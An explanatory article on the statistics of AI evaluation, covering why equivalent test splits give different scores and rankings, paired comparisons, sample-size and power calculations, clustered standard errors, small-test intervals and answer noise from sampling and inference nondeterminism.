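# How noisy model comparisons are when test splits are supposed to be equivalent

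## Test splits, and the ways two of them can disagree

A test set is a collection of items, such as questions, images, prompts or tasks, that researchers use to measure how well an AI model does something. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right or, in safety testing, the harm rate, which is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. A test split is a set of items that researchers use only for scoring, never for training. Two test splits count as equivalent when their makers intend both as samples of the same population of items. Such splits still often give the same model different scores, and sometimes rank two models in a different order.

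Disagreement between splits matters because the items in a test usually stand in for a larger population of items. A thousand arithmetic problems, for example, represent all the arithmetic problems that anyone might pose. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole of it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been on the list. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in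 generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is all that counts for a driving-theory exam with published questions. For most AI tests, the reader wants to know about generalized accuracy, and scoring the models on a second split is one way to learn about it.

### Luck in the draw

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. This gap is too small to conclude that B is better. If A can answer half of all such questions, it could easily have scored 45 or 55 on a different hundred. This variation, which comes from which items were drawn, is called item noise. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of items would give. Here it is 5 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items,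 so reducing it to 2.5 would take 400 questions.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For model A, that is from about 40% to about 60%. Over many samples, intervals computed this way contain the true value 95% of the time.

The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions. Wang uses the analogy of two exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. A paired comparison removes that doubt by comparing two models question by question on the same test, so that shared difficulty cancels. Suppose that A and B are both right on 45 of the hundred questions and both wrong on 43, that A alone is right on 5, and that B alone is right on 7. Their results differ on only twelve questions, so the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points,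 against about 7 if each model had answered a separate set of a hundred questions. B's two-point lead is still well within the noise.

Pairing also raises the power of the significance test, the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. With a hundred items and a true lead of five points for B, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the lead about 30% of the time with pairing and about 11% without. Both rates are low, and test sets of this size are not unusual.

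### Three parts of a gap

Item noise would make any two splits differ a little, by an amount that anyone can calculate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran into something larger. They rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on the new ImageNet set the models lost 11 to 14 points, though their order hardly changed. The new set had 10,000 images, enough to put the 95% interval within one point either way, so luck in the draw could not explain the loss. To reason about what could, they split the gap into three parts:

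$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is a model's error rate, $S$ is the old test split, $D$ is the population it was drawn from, and $S'$ and $D'$ are the new split and its population. The formula is trivially true because the middle terms cancel, but it is useful because each bracketed term has a different cause.

The term $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap. It arises when researchers choose or tune models on the test set, which inflates the score. Training on the test items is the extreme case, and a milder one is trying fifty settings and keeping whichever scores best. Even for a model that nobody tuned on the old split, this term would not be exactly zero, because it also includes the old split's item noise.

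The bracketed term $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, the change that arises because the new items come from a slightly different population. It is not due to chance. If the people who assembled the new set let through more awkward photographs, adding more photographs chosen the same way will not remove the gap.

The remaining term, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, is the item noise of the new split. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap. Adaptivity cannot affect it, since the new split did not exist when the developers built the model.

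Suppose a model gets 20% of the old items and 30% of the new ones wrong, and its error rates on the old and new populations are 22% and 29%. The ten-point loss then consists of two points between the old test set and its population, seven points between the two populations, and one point of bad luck in the new draw. Nobody can observe the 22% or the 29%, so an evaluator cannot tell from one model's two scores whether researchers have overfitted to the old test set through reuse or the new one is harder.

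To tell whether models scored lower on fresh items because of tuning on the test set or because the new images were harder, Recht and colleagues scored many models from a decade of research. If tuning were the cause, later models should lose the most, since they came after more rounds of it. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if the new images were just harder.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) ask what justifies trusting a test score, and they arrive at nearly the same list. They name three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. Reusing the test set violates the first condition, changing the recipe violates the second, and a small sample leaves item noise large. They note that some reuse is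 tolerable, but it may make the margin of error much wider, so the same confidence requires more items.

### What language models add

The formula suits image classifiers, which usually return the same label for the same picture, and whose label either matches the answer key or does not. Neither assumption holds for language models.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each word partly at random. The resulting variation in scores is answer noise. Wang shows that the total variance of a score is the variance between items (item noise) plus the average variance within an item (answer noise). Suppose two models both score 50% on 100 questions, but one always gets the same half right while the other has a 50% chance of being right on every question. A new sample of questions would move both scores by about 5 points. Rerunning the same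 questions would leave the first score unchanged but again move the second by about 5 points. Reruns therefore reveal only answer noise. Fixing the random seed makes the answers repeatable, but Wang calls this remedy brittle because it works only for the exact same model.

Free-form answers also have to be graded, usually by another AI model when the test is large. The judge is the model or classifier, together with its instructions, that decides whether a response counts as correct or harmful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding items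 to the test does not average out the effect of the choice of judge. In Messing's simulations, the ordinary confidence interval contains the true value less often as the test grows, because it narrows around a score that still depends on the judge.

A judge's instructions matter as well as its identity. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) moved one model's harm rate from 13.3% to 37.5% by changing only the wording of a single judge's instructions. A judge can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which could be mistaken for an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this in 25 judges by comparing each judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks.

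If the same judge graded both splits, much of its general strictness or leniency cancels in the difference between the scores. If the makers of the new split switched to a newer judge, the change in strictness shifts that difference and looks exactly like a distribution gap.

### Scores and order

A difference in scores between two splits may or may not change how the models rank. For example, someone might test three models on an old split and two candidate replacements, X and Y.

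| Model | Old split | Split X | Split Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 75% |

A new test split can differ from the original in average score or in how it ranks models. Suppose every model scores ten points lower on split X but the ranking stays the same, while on split Y the average is unchanged but the ranking is reversed. Someone who checked only the average would accept Y and reject X. That would be a mistake for anyone choosing between models, but correct for a regulator who wants to know whether a typical model meets a fixed threshold.

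The decomposition explains the difference because it applies to each model separately. When the gap between splits is about the same for every model, the scores move together and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the gap varies between models by more than the difference in their scores. This could happen if, for example, split Y contains more geometry and model C is good at geometry.

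A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It is 1 between the old split and X, and −1 between the old split and Y. If only A and B had swapped places, two of the three pairs would agree and tau would be 0.33. Spearman's rho is based on how many positions each model moved, and for that same swap it is 0.5. With few models, a rank correlation can be high even when an important swap has occurred. Across Zhang's rewordings, the average tau between rankings of six models was 0.89, which means that roughly one of the fifteen pairs swapped. A rank interval is the range of leaderboard positions that a single model could hold, given the noise. A model listed third with a rank interval from second to sixth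 has not clearly beaten the three models below it.

The evidence so far suggests that model rankings hold up better than absolute scores when the test data changes. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately shifted the make-up of the test data and compared the resulting rankings with those from random subsamples. The shifts affected rankings less than absolute performance, though the features of the data that mattered most were not always the same for both. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the history of the field from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carried over reliably from one image dataset to the next while accuracy figures carried over poorly.

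That record comes largely from image classifiers trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different, mostly undisclosed, collections of text. The essay also points out that one language model may rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test, an advantage that may not carry over to a new split.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

The expected disagreement between two test splits depends on what their makers mean by "equivalent". In the strictest sense, someone collects a pool of, say, 20,000 items and splits them at random into two sets. Both sets then sample the same population, so the distribution gap is zero. If researchers work with one set for years while the other stays hidden, any difference beyond noise must come from adaptivity. Recht and colleagues describe this as one way to run their test, but they knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet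 or CIFAR-10.

They had to settle for a replication test set, a new set built by repeating the procedure used for an old one. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions, but still found the old distributions "astonishingly hard to replicate". A written procedure doesn't specify everything, such as who labels the items, what they are paid and how the task looks on their screens. Each of those choices can make the items a little easier or harder, so a distribution gap is always possible, and nobody knows its size in advance.

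In the loosest usage, two tests are equivalent if they cover the same topic, such as two sets of mathematics problems or two lists of harmful requests from different teams. These tests do not sample a shared population. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" for the step from one benchmark to another, and "generalization" for the step from a score to the population behind the same benchmark. Extrapolation requires evidence that performance carries over between related tests, which a bigger sample from either test does not provide. Replication test sets fall between generalization and extrapolation, and Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the rebuilt ImageNet under both.

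Educational testing has more precise terms for this. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) glossary defines alternate forms of a test as versions that measure the same constructs in the same ways and follow the same content and statistical specifications. A glossary from the National Academies Press reserves the term "parallel forms" for versions with equal average scores, equal spreads and equal correlations with other measures, in any given population of test takers. Because this definition depends on how the two versions behave, it has to be checked with data. The rebuilt ImageNet set closely follows the original's procedure, but its average scores are more than eleven points lower, so it is not a parallel form.

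## How much a comparison moves when the questions are redrawn

Two models can rank in a different order on two test sets drawn at random from the same pool, even if nothing was tuned on either set. How often this happens depends on the true gap between the models, the number of items, and how often one model is right where the other is wrong.

In the running example, model A can answer 70% of all questions in the population and model B can answer 72%. Each test set has 500 items.

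### From the error of a score to the error of a gap

Each item scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gets a share $p$ of the population right, the variance of its score on a single random item is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independently drawn items divides that variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

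For model A this is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500}$, or 2.05 percentage points. For model B it is 2.01.

If each model answered a separate set of 500 questions, the two errors would be independent and their variances would add. The standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 2.01^2}$, about 2.87 points, which is larger than the gap.

When both models answer the same questions, what matters is the difference on each item. That difference is +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Write $q_B$ and $q_A$ for the shares of items on which only B or only A is right. The average difference is $q_B - q_A$ and the average squared difference is $q_A + q_B$, so

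$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_B - q_A)^2}{n}}$$

Items on which the models agree affect this formula only by counting towards $n$. A typical result for the running example looks like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 302 | 48 |
| A wrong | 58 | 92 |

Model A scores 350 out of 500 and model B scores 360. They disagree on 106 items, and the paired standard error is just over 2.05 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only those 106 items. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 58 to 48 would occur more than a third of the time. Wang shows that this approach gives practically the same answer as the bootstrap, which recomputes the gap on many random resamples of the items.

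### A rule of thumb for the paired error

The paired formula requires the disagreement rate, which developers rarely publish. Wang measured the paired variance on many tests for pairs of models with similar accuracy, and found that when each model gives one answer per item, it is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's score. Readers can therefore estimate the error of a paired gap from a published accuracy and the number of items. In the running example, the rule gives a variance of 0.21 and a standard error of 2.05 points, which includes both answer noise and item noise because each model answered only once.

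The rule makes sense if questions vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose each model has a probability $u$ of answering a given question correctly. The models then disagree on it with probability $2u(1-u)$. If $u$ were 0.7 for every question, they would disagree on 42% of questions, and pairing would gain nothing. If $u$ were either 0 or 1 for every question, they would never disagree. Wang found that real tests lie in between, with many questions near each extreme. The U-shaped distribution Beta$(p, 1-p)$ fits the data well, and under it the average disagreement is $p(1-p)$, or 21% when $p$ is 0.7.

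*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides a check of the rule on different data, from 40 comparisons among five small open models on four tests. An unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, close to the factor of 2 that the rule implies. But the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so the rule is a guide only to the typical pair.

The rule fails in some recognisable cases. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, models that score near chance are mostly guessing, so all questions are about equally hard for them and the variance is closer to $2p(1-p)$. When two models give nearly identical answers, the variance is lower than the rule predicts. Kotawala found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between the item scores of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The rule corresponds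 to a correlation of 0.5, so at 0.99 the true variance is about a fiftieth of what it predicts.

Wang also reports outliers from SWE-Fixer, a coding system that uses a deterministic filter where other systems would draw another answer from the model. All the evidence for the rule comes from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and it leaves out any effect of related questions. An analyst who has the item-level results should compute the variance directly.

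### How often two splits pick different winners

Across possible test sets of 500 items, the measured gap is roughly normally distributed around the true 2 points, with a standard error of 2.05 points. B comes out ahead whenever the measured gap is above zero, which has a probability of $\Phi(2/2.05)$, or about 83.5%, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

The chance that A leads on one of two independent splits and B leads on the other is $2 \times 0.835 \times 0.165$, or about 28%. The gaps between the models on two such splits typically differ by $\sqrt{2} \times 2.05$, or 2.9 points, so a four-point lead on one and a tie on the other would not be unusual.

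| Items per split | Standard error of the gap | One split has the right order | Two splits disagree | Lead is significant on one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 67% | 44% | 7% |
| 500 | 2.05 points | 83.5% | 27% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 92% | 15% | 28% |
| 4,100 | 0.7 points | 99.7% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | over 99.99% | about 0.001% | 99% |

With 10,000 items, the true gap is more than four standard errors wide, and two splits rank the models differently about once in 78,000 tries. If that happens, item noise is a very poor explanation, and a distribution gap or an adaptivity gap is a more natural one. With 500 items, a reversal is almost no evidence about whether the two sets are equivalent.

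The third and fifth columns of the table are useful for different decisions. Someone who must choose one of the two models today should take the one that scores higher on 500 items, since that choice is right five times out of six. But B's lead is statistically significant only 16% of the time, so it usually won't support a published claim that B is better.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used item-level scores for 470 models from a public leaderboard to test how often small subsets of several benchmarks put two models in the same order as the larger sets they came from. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, subsets of 10 items matched the larger set's order at most 65% of the time, even when the researchers used methods designed to pick the most informative items. Random subsets of 500 items matched it more than 90% of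 the time.

That is better than the 83.5% in the running example, probably because many of the leaderboard's models make similar mistakes. A correlation of about 0.7 between item scores would be enough to explain the difference. Comparisons among models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores, were less stable. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters had less than an 80% chance of keeping their order. An overall rank correlation can hide this because it also counts the many pairs whose scores are far enough apart to order easily.

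### How many items a comparison needs

A measured lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of test sets to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, at 2.80 in total. Setting the true gap $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the paired variance for one item. With $\sigma^2 = 0.21$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the answer is roughly 4,100 items. Because the gap enters as a square, a one-point gap would take more than 16,000. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the two-point gap would need about 8,100 items for each model.

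Miller works through a similar case, finds that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and so advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The example assumes no answer noise, which is realistic only if an evaluator can read the model's probability for each answer instead of sampling one. With single sampled answers at 70% accuracy, detecting the same gap takes about 1,830 questions by Wang's rule.

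Standard software makes it easy to underestimate how many test items a comparison needs. Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and a user may try to adapt the output by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. Kotawala shows that this shortcut gives about half the correct number with three of five common formulas and tools, including G*Power and R's pwr package. The error arises because the user applies the correction to the variance of one model, but the difference has variance from both. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028. A test with half the items it needs has about 51% power instead of 80%.

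Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 500 items, a lead must be at least 4 points to be significant. The true lead is 2 points, so every significant result in B's favour shows at least double the true lead. About one significant result in a hundred would put A ahead.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that each item is drawn independently, but in many tests the items come in groups. The makers of a reading test might draw 100 passages and write five questions about each. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions, so drawing new passages would move the score more than the formula for 500 independent items predicts.

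Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use for such data. Write $d_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ in group $c$ minus the overall average score. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i d_{i,c}\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

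Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A standard error 3.05 times as large means a variance 9.3 times as large, so the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

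For planning, survey statisticians use a simpler formula called the design effect. With $m$ questions in each group, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between questions in the same group. If the 500 items in the running example came from 100 passages and the differences between the two models had a $\rho$ of 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.4. Two splits would disagree about the winner 33% of the time, up from 27%, and detecting the gap would take about 5,800 items.

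Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew many test sets from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test with variants of each problem generated from a template. When each set had 100 problems from 100 different templates, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, and it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

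On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the effect was much weaker. The correlation within a repository was about 0.04, and taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The usual corrections need a fair number of groups to work. The clustered bootstrap resamples whole repositories from the test results, and its intervals covered the target 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu got coverage close to 95% by estimating $\rho$ from other systems' published results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

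When two models answer the same questions, clustering matters only in the differences between their results. A hard passage that hurts both models equally cancels out, but a subject in which one model is unusually strong does not. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups and found that, for one pair of models, the overall gap of 6.6 points varied greatly by subject. Detecting that gap would have required 432 items without clustering, but with clustering it required 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the test.

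That correction is appropriate for a reader who wants to know how the models compare across other subjects. If the second test set would contain the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects add no random variation, and the correction overstates how much two splits would disagree. Qiu demonstrates the difference on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Letting the mix of subjects and difficulty levels vary from draw to draw nearly tripled the standard deviation of the score. With the mix held fixed, the ordinary intervals contained the target 99% of the time.

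### Tests with only a few dozen questions

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a normal curve, and on a standard error estimated from the same score. Both can be unreliable when there are few items. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the model could never fail. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

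*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrapping didn't fix the problem. If a model answers all 20 items on a test correctly, every resample is also all correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

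For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that true accuracy and not at the observed score. Writing $\hat{p}$ for the observed score and $z$ for 1.96, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

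The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For model A's 350 out of 500, each end is within 0.2 points of the ordinary interval. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely performs about as well. The Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods gave intervals with the right coverage for small tests with grouped questions or paired models. Their main simulations somewhat favour those methods because the simulated data follow the same assumptions as the Bayesian analysis. When they varied the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones. Wang is less worried about the ordinary method and notes that with 100 questions its errors are significant only in the tails of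 the distribution. For a test that size, it is more important to notice how wide any correct interval is than to replace the ordinary one.

Paired comparisons can instead be tested exactly, by computing the coin-toss probabilities directly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses this exact version of McNemar's test below 25 disagreements and the normal approximation above. Five disagreements that all favour the same model would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so significance takes at least six, or 10 percentage points on a 60-task test. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a system that truly improved on 5% of tasks would reach significance on a test of that size only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting the improvement reliably would take 157 tasks. These figures assume that the improved system never fails a task the old one solved,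 and any such failures would raise the number of tasks needed.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small tests and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software does not report statistics for fewer than 15. Arawjo also found that an existing Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results performs worse above about 125 items, so no single method suits every test size.

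### A long record of tests that were too small

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) asked whether the standard language tests of the time could detect the improvements researchers were claiming. For each test in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test would detect 80% of the time. For SST-2, a 1,821-item test of recognising positive and negative opinions, that gain was 1.02 points, while the average claimed gain was 0.57. For MRPC, which has 1,725 items, the figures were 1.62 and 0.63. The larger tests did better. MNLI, with nearly 10,000 items, could detect a gain of 0.67 points, and the average claimed gain was 0.97.

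Because the best models already scored above 90% on these tests, a test of under 2,000 items could detect a gain of about one point. Wang's rule, derived five years later from different models, gives a threshold of 1.08 points for SST-2, which is nearly the same.

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. They based this on the accuracies and typical rates of agreement, because most of the papers reported no significance test and no item-level results. The mismatch on the smallest tests is too large to depend on the details of the estimate.

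Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. In Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, seven pairs of models were within two points of each other. All seven comparisons fell short of 80% power, even on tests with up to 10,000 items. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks on which a judge model grades answers from 0 to 5. The smallest difference that these benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28.

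Newer tests are often smaller than the ones Card and colleagues criticised, because difficult tasks are expensive to write and check. Bowyer and colleagues list MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and a contest-mathematics test with 15 problems. If two models each pass about half of a 75-task test, their true pass rates have to differ by about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

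A test made of hard tasks needs as many items as any other if current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail those tasks, because luck can still determine which of two models scores higher. Defenders of small tests can reply that hard tasks are more informative because nobody can pass them by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as an important open problem, where one success would be enough. But a model will usually fail a task that hard, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from the failure.

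## How much a comparison moves when the answers are redrawn

The 2.05-point standard error in the running example includes answer noise as well as item noise, so the gap between models A and B would change even if both answered the same 500 questions again.

### Why one question gets several answers

Answer noise arises because the software makes a random choice at every token (a word or piece of a word), and one different token early in a long calculation can change the final answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly that choice favours the tokens with the highest probability under the model. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answer never changes.

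A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to how servers batch requests. The batch size affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how many other people are using the server.

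These rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" in one run and a hundredth of a point less likely in another. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to the MATH-500 problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit. Two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points.

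Exact repeatability is possible, but it slows generation. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic doubles the memory and time needed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that reproduces answers exactly, even with random sampling from a fixed seed, but runs about 34% slower on average.

Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but not representative, because it preserves whatever luck the model had the first time. Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree more often without necessarily reducing the total noise. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Answer noise was the larger part at 0.8, and item noise was the larger part at 0.2. At a low temperature, a model that would get a question right 60%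 of the time tends to settle on one answer, so reruns agree, but whether that answer is correct still depends on luck.

### Splitting the variance

Let $A$ be a model's score on a randomly drawn item $x$, and let $\epsilon$ stand for the random choices made while it answers. The law of total variance splits the variance of $A$ into item noise and answer noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{item noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{answer noise}}$$

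If the model gets item $i$ right with probability $p_i$ and its average accuracy is $p$, the first term is the average of $(p_i - p)^2$ and the second is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. They always add to $p(1-p)$. Under the U-shaped distribution that fits Wang's data, each term is exactly half the total, or 0.105 for a model with 70% accuracy.

For the gap between two models on the same items, the split is

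$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]-\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[B]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[B]\big]$$

Pairing shrinks the first term because shared difficulty cancels. It doesn't shrink the other two, because the models make their random choices independently and so their answer noise adds up.

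Wang estimated answer noise and item noise from millions of item-level results in public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The MATH-500 data included about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to estimate the two separately. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had only one answer per task, so Wang could estimate only the total noise. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, paired answer noise was usually larger than paired item noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from answers was about twice that from items, so answer noise made up about four-fifths of the variance.

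Besides CRUXEval at low temperature, some Llama models were exceptions. Their answers were more repeatable than expected, so they had more item noise. Wang thinks the cause was probably faulty settings.

An evaluator with only a few answers per item can easily overestimate item noise. The average of five answers still contains a fifth of the answer noise, which inflates the variance of those averages across items. In Wang's test on MATH-500, the estimate of paired item variance was off by about 70% without a correction for this, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

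### What repeated answers buy

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/164}$, or about 4 points. For the gap between two models scored separately it is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, about 5.5 points, so a gap has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Wang's table rounds the standard error up to 6 and therefore gives 12:

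| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The two middle rows match because item noise and answer noise each contribute about half of the unpaired variance. Averaging removes the answer noise, and pairing removes most of the item noise. With both, the only remaining noise comes from differences in which problems are hard for each model, and the smallest significant lead falls from about 18 problems to between three and seven. A true gap of that size would reach significance only half the time, and 80% power would require a gap of about 3 to 6 points.

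The same arithmetic applies to models A and B, with their true gap of 2 points and 500 items. If answer noise makes up four-fifths of the paired variance, as on MATH-500, averaging has these effects:

| Answers per item | Standard error of the gap | Two splits disagree | Lead is significant on one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 points | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.30 points | 12% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.08 points | 6% | 45% |
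| Unlimited | 0.92 points | 3% | 59% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Unlimited repeats would be worth as much as five times the number of items.

The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error from item noise was only about a sixth of that from answer noise. With one answer per task, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised it to 3.5.

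When new items are as easy to get as repeated answers, adding items is better because each one reduces both kinds of noise. In the running example, collecting ten answers per model to each of 500 items gives a standard error of 1.08 points, while collecting one answer to each of 5,000 items would give 0.65. Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls over a pool of 200 MMLU questions and found that repeating each call added little. Adding questions helped most, and once the questions ran out, varying the wording of the prompt was the next best option. Repeats make more sense for tests like HumanEval, where the number of items is fixed.

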